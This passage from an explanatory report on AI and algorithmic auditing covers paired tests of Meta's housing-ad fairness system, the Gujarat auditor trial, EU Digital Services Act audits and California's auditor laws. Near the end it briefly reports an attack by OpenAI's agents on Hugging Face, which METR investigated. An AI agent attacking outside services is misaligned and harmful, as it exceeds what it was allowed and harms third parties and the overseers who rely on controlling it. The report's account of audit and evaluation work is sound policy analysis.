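Imana and colleagues bought such ads and ran each one twice for a day on a budget of $20, once with the system and once without. The system is supposed to start when an advertiser labels an ad as housing, but Meta forbids running real housing ads without that label. The researchers therefore used ads for other things, including golf, a hair product and university courses, and labelled one copy of each as housing. They targeted lists of North Carolina voters with equal numbers of Black and white people and of women and men. They tested six ads for both sex and race and ran each test three times, which gave them 36 pairs.

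In all 18 tests for race, the system reduced the variance from above 10% to below 10%, and in 15 of them to below 5%. The system had less to correct for sex, because the variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 tests (83%) without it. That share is close to Meta's final target of 84.5%, so a high figure in Meta's reports does not necessarily mean that the system changed much.

The researchers did not know what eligible audience Meta used, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads that ran with the system. This favours the system, since those ads tend to be close to their own average. But the estimate closely matched the mix of people on the lists whom Meta could link to accounts, which is good evidence that the improvement was real.

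Along with the improvement, the system on average reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. The two copies of each ad went to different groups of voters and may have faced different competition, although repeating the tests should have evened out some of these differences.

The researchers also tried a simpler method, dividing the $20 equally among separate campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. This usually reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. Advertisers could not do this through Meta's ordinary options, because the settlement bans targeting by race or sex, but Meta could divide the budget for them. The loss of reach therefore resulted from Meta's design and was not necessary for fairness.

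### Jobs and credit, where no target applied

Meta voluntarily extended the system to ads for jobs and credit, without court-enforced targets. Imana and colleagues compared the system with and without a legal obligation by running the hair product ad under each label. Without the system, 60–65% of the ad's audience was Black. The share fell to 43–44% with the housing label, close to the estimated 42% of the eligible audience, but was still 55–60% with the job and credit labels.

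This is some of the best evidence that a binding target changes what a company does, because the company, the ad and the general method were the same across ad categories. The evidence comes from a single ad, though, and Meta may have had technical reasons to treat the categories differently. Publicity had pushed face analysis companies to improve their products. Meta had also faced years of criticism over its ads, but in this test it made a large correction only where a court could require one.

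### Meeting the targets without reaching more people

The targets measure shares of impressions, which can become equal without anyone gaining a better chance of seeing an ad. In an example from Imana and colleagues, 100 men see an ad once each and one woman sees it 100 times. If half the eligible audience is female, the variance is zero. A target based on reach, the number of different people who see an ad, would avoid this flaw.

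Meta can also narrow a gap by showing an ad to fewer people in the group that sees it most, which researchers call levelling down. If an ad reaches 600 women and 400 men once each, and half the eligible audience is female, showing it to only 400 women reduces the variance from 10% to zero, but no additional men see it. Something similar happened with the hair product ad, which reached fewer people in both groups in four of six comparisons.

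The targets count every ad equally, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Meta could therefore leave the largest ads uncorrected and still comply. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect from nearly 33,000 political ads, assuming that housing ads vary in size similarly. The target for race allows 19% of ads to exceed a variance of 10%. If those were the largest 19%, they would account for 79% of all impressions. There is no evidence that Meta left the largest ads uncorrected, but the researchers recommend separate targets for large and small ads.

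Even without these flaws, the system would affect only who sees an ad. The targets do not cover whether those people respond or whether a landlord accepts them as tenants.

### After June 2026

The agreement and the court's power to enforce the targets were due to end on 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether Meta still runs the system. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, dates from January 2025 and lists five reports by the reviewer, the last covering the months to August 2024. Meta's duty to report continued for almost two more years, but the settlement did not require anyone to publish the reports.

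The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta, and the government's promise not to sue over these practices lasted only as long as the agreement. But a new case based on unequal outcomes alone looks unlikely, given the Justice Department's recent opinion against liability on that basis in employment.

Researchers could check whether the system still works by repeating the 36 paired tests, without a lawsuit or Meta's permission. The 72 ads would cost $1,440 at $20 each.

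## Rules that bind auditors and require an answer: Gujarat, the European Union and California

Meta needed the Justice Department's approval for the firm that reviewed its housing ads, but companies usually have much more freedom to choose their auditors. A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how far that freedom can distort audits of factory pollution. It is the best evidence on a question that also affects AI. The European Union lets the largest online platforms choose their auditors but requires them to respond to the findings in writing. In September 2026 California passed two laws on AI auditors, neither of which requires companies to be audited.

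### The Gujarat trial

Many factories in Gujarat have to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit by a private firm. Each factory normally chose its auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor who reported a violation could lose the client to one who didn't.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, published in 2013, compared this system with a new one. For two years, 233 plants followed the new rules and 240 kept the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

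- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- A separate team repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were close to those of the re-checks.

Under the old system, auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles such as soot, but the re-checks put the share at 59%. So at least 52% of plants broke the limit but had an audit showing that they met it.

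Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met a limit. Some worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that their incentives mattered more than their skill.

The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would move a plant from the middle of the ranking to a point where about 58% of plants were dirtier. The dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish, made most of the reductions. Honest audits would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had been unable to close plants.

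The trial cannot show which change mattered most, because the plants got nearly all of them together. A government that copied only the random assignment might see a smaller effect.

### How far the result applies to AI

AI auditors face the same conflict of interest, and the poor quality of many of New York's published audits fits the Gujarat result. Gujarat's re-checks would be harder to copy for AI. Engineers who measure the same chimney should get about the same figure, and the law sets the limit, but two honest auditors of a hiring tool can disagree widely if only one of them pools data across jobs. A re-check would catch invented data or bad arithmetic, but it could not show that either auditor was wrong unless a rule specified the method. Without such a rule, a bonus for accuracy would reward auditors for guessing which method the re-checker preferred.

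The case for not letting companies choose their own auditors is, if anything, stronger for AI than it was in Gujarat. An AI auditor can often please a client by choosing a favourable method, which is harder to detect and easier to defend than writing down a false number, as a Gujarat auditor had to do.

Assigning auditors at random and repeating their tests would also be difficult in practice. AI auditing is a young and specialised trade, so an auditor assigned at random might know little about the product. Software changes, so a team that repeated a test two months later might be testing a different version. Either the first auditor would have to keep the data and a record of the version, or the developer would have to keep the old version running.

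### The European Union's duty to adopt or explain

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the sale of illegal goods or harm to children. They must also explain their recommender systems, the software that decides what each user sees. An outside auditor checks every year whether they comply.

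The European Commission added ChatGPT to the list in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million ChatGPT users in the EU and has until the end of December to comply (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). ChatGPT's first audit is still to come.

The platform chooses the auditor and pays the fee, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. Under the Act, the fee cannot depend on the result, and the auditor cannot have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months. The platform must change auditors after ten consecutive years. But the Act does not provide for repeating a random sample of the auditors' tests.

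Its main innovation is that the platform must respond to the audit. The auditor gives an opinion on each of the platform's duties, which can be positive, positive with comments or negative. In either of the last two cases, the auditor must recommend specific measures. The platform then has a month to write an implementation report. For each recommendation, it must describe what it will do, or explain why it refuses and describe any alternative measures it has taken. The platform sends the audit and its reply to the Commission and publishes both with confidential material removed.

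The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to respond to their audits, while New York's hiring law requires no such response. But a platform can meet this requirement with a weak explanation. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act, though it must itself establish the breach.

### What the first audits found

Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 19 services that published their first audits in late 2024, 18 of which received a negative overall verdict. Failure on one duty can make the whole verdict negative, so these verdicts make the results look worse than they are. The opinions on separate duties are more informative. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first round with the second, which covered 23 services.

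| Auditor's opinion on each duty | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The table leaves out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, so a platform could appear to improve when it had not. Suppose an auditor gives negative opinions on 11 of 100 duties. The next year the platform has changed nothing, but the auditor declines to judge five of the 11. The negative share falls from 11% to about 6% (6 of 95).

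Some of the improvement is probably real. In the second round, no auditor gave a negative opinion on the duties on recommender systems, and platforms did better at publishing transparency reports and avoiding manipulative design. Some platforms added contact points and support for more languages, though often only halfway through the year. Other problems persisted. In 43% of the second-round reports, the auditor gave a negative opinion on whether the platform promptly told people who had reported illegal content about its decision and how to challenge it.

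It is hard to say how much of this the audits caused, because the Commission was also investigating many of the same platforms and there is no comparison group, unlike in Gujarat. KPMG also audits platforms, including TikTok, so it has some interest in showing that audits work.

### X replaces its auditor

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one of the 19 to give negative opinions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports FTI's finding that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation and advertising affected those risks. X told FTI that it had separately assessed risks from its use of data, but did not produce that assessment.

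X refused to implement FTI's recommendations on these duties. It said that the Commission was already investigating, that the meaning of the duties was uncertain and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. Albert considers this a weak excuse for disregarding the findings altogether. X then hired a different firm, BDO, for the second round.

BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold judgement, in many cases, on duties the Commission is investigating, and it followed that advice. According to KPMG, BDO gave no negative opinions on individual duties, but its overall verdict was negative because of the number of open investigations. X may have had other reasons for changing auditors, and some audit systems require regular changes. But a platform that can replace a critical auditor with one whose policy is to withhold judgement has much the same power as a Gujarat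 factory owner.

Pornhub's audit shows how the duty to explain can work when the auditor rejects the company's explanation. Pornhub refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would endanger adult users' privacy and drive people to less safe sites. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI, which also audits Pornhub, rejected this argument and found the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Children are no better protected, but regulators now have the company's reasons and the auditor's response.

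### What the auditors left out

The industry group's advice left large gaps. Holznagel (2025), *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, lists 14 provisions on which Ernst & Young (EY) reached no conclusion for Facebook. EY explained that the Commission might hold evidence the firm had not seen. Holznagel finds no basis in the Act for withholding a conclusion on that ground and points out that an audit is especially useful where a regulator already suspects a problem.

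Auditors also tended to let platforms define the standard. EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on how to interpret the law. The Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, for example. Facebook's definition begins at seven violations in a year, which lead to a 24-hour block. EY reported this definition without assessing whether it was strict enough. (Readers did at least learn what the definition was.)

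Few auditors tested the algorithms in any depth. EY wrote in its YouTube audit that it expressed no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026), a study of the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, attributes much of the problem to methods borrowed from financial auditing. Under these methods, an auditor checks at one moment that a control exists and works as documented. That suits financial records, but a recommender system responds differently to each user and keeps changing.

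They propose that auditors create simulated users and record what the platform shows them. This can reveal errors that an auditor would miss by only checking that a feature exists. For example, TikTok tells users why it has recommended a video. In earlier research they cite, researchers ran test accounts that had never posted a comment and found that TikTok explained 34% of the videos with "You commented on similar videos".

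### Fines under the Act

There is no clear public example of an audit leading to a fine. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties, but it began investigating the breaches in 2023, before any audit existed. The Commission bases such decisions on its own findings, though Albert notes that audits can add to the evidence it considers.

The European Commission imposed the largest fine, €550 million, on the marketplace AliExpress in July 2026 for failing to properly assess and reduce the risk of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products (*Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). AliExpress's first auditor had declined to give an opinion on the duties to assess and reduce such risks because the Commission was investigating them, so the regulator had no audit verdict on those duties to use.

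The Commission could fix part of this without new legislation by stating that an open investigation is no reason to withhold an opinion. By December 2025 it had not done so.

### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 regulates AI auditors, and SB 813 creates an official status, "independent verification organisation", for the more expert ones. The table follows the enacted texts as given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

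| | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it applies to | Anyone who audits the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law on AI | Auditors who want the official status |
| Start date | The state must open a register by 1 January 2029, and unregistered auditors may not work from that day | The state must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028 |
| Payment by the audited company | Allowed if reasonable | Allowed at market rates, but not if it depends on the result |
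| Who receives information | The company gets the audit report | The state gets a yearly report on the auditor's methods and funding, but not on audit results |
| Does any company need an audit? | No | No |

To register under AB 1405, an auditor must describe its services, qualifications and procedures and pay a fee, but does not have to pass an examination. The law forbids auditors from assessing their own work or having an interest in the company they audit that could reasonably impair their judgement. Anyone who had a major role in the audited matter as a company employee in the previous 12 months cannot work on the audit.

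An earlier version of the law would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there while taking part in the audit, so they can apply the day after it ends.

Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own independence rules instead. The state can remove other auditors from the register for violations, but it must send complaints about accountants to the board that licenses them. This avoids duplicate rules, and accountants have long experience of independence requirements. However, the big accounting firms produced most of the DSA audits that Holznagel criticised.

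AB 1405 requires the audit report to list every deficiency and, where appropriate, a remedy. The company does not have to adopt the remedy, explain a refusal or show the report to anyone. A future law could add these duties, but these two laws let the company ignore the report.

### Whether an audit can protect a company in court

The original version of SB 813 would have rewarded developers for having their AI models certified by a private body approved by the state. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield".

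A shield would have given developers a strong reason to submit to a voluntary audit. But it would have given them a reason to seek the most lenient certifier, and certifiers a reason to be lenient. If a certifier made a mistake, anyone injured as a result would have borne much of the loss.

The legislature dropped the presumption. Under the final law, having had an audit in line with the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can therefore cite its audit, and a judge or jury can decide how much weight to give it. The clause requires only that the developer had an audit, not that it passed, so the injured person's lawyers have reason to ask for the report. If the report lists a deficiency that the developer ignored, the audit could help their case more than the developer's.

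### Arguments for and against the laws

Supporters see the laws as groundwork. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists several California bills that would have required AI audits, including an early version of the state's frontier AI law, SB 53. By July 2026 none had passed with that requirement. The committee suspected that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who could conduct an audit and to what standard. Business groups had made the same objection, calling the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent". If they were right, California had to define who counts as a qualified auditor before it could require companies to hire one.

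TechNet, a trade association, warned that Ohio and Connecticut were developing their own versions of the rules and that a company might face conflicting definitions of good practice. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill's proposed seven-member commission could not know enough about every use of AI. The final law has no commission and instead requires a state agency to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

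A more basic weakness is that the laws are voluntary for developers. Those that expect a bad result can stay away, as with voluntary labels, and an auditor known to be strict may find few clients. Illinois legislators went further in May 2026 and passed a bill that would require the largest frontier developers to have a yearly independent audit. State officials could read the full report, and the developer would have to publish a summary. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that California's laws were also a first step and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

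### What auditors need to see

Even an honest auditor can miss a serious problem without enough access. The DSA gives auditors a right to all relevant data, including data about algorithms, so the shallow tests in the first round were largely the auditors' choice. AB 1405 gives auditors no such right and only requires them to state in the report what they could not examine, which at least warns a careful reader.

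The access an auditor needs depends on the question the audit is meant to answer. To calculate an impact ratio, an auditor needs records of real applicants and the tool's decisions about them. To judge whether a frontier model is dangerous, an evaluator needs the model itself, ideally without its usual safeguards, and answers from the developer's staff. Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that the law should give evaluators unredacted risk reports and access to a developer's most capable models, and leave them mostly free to publish their conclusions. It also suggested paying evaluators from a common pool, much as the central fund paid auditors in Gujarat.

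Evaluators can depend on developers for computing power as well as fees. METR's investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR still published embarrassing findings. But few non-profits could pay that much themselves, so a developer can limit an investigation by providing fewer credits.

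Some of the most revealing audits, such as Gender Shades, were done by people no company had hired. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho, 2022) argues that AI policy should protect such outsiders as well as regulate hired auditors. Outsiders can choose questions that the company would rather avoid, and the company cannot replace them. But they often have to break a platform's terms of use to collect data, for example by creating test accounts, and so risk a lawsuit or a ban. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political ads. Companies can also withdraw access that they grant voluntarily. Pymetrics, for example, had the right to end its agreement with researchers at 30 days' notice.

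Raji and her colleagues recommend legal protection for outside auditors, a board to oversee them, and a national system for reporting harm from AI, which would help auditors decide what to investigate. The DSA partly meets these recommendations by requiring the largest platforms to give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks. In the second round of audits, auditors gave no platform a negative opinion on this duty, but KPMG notes that they had done little testing of it.
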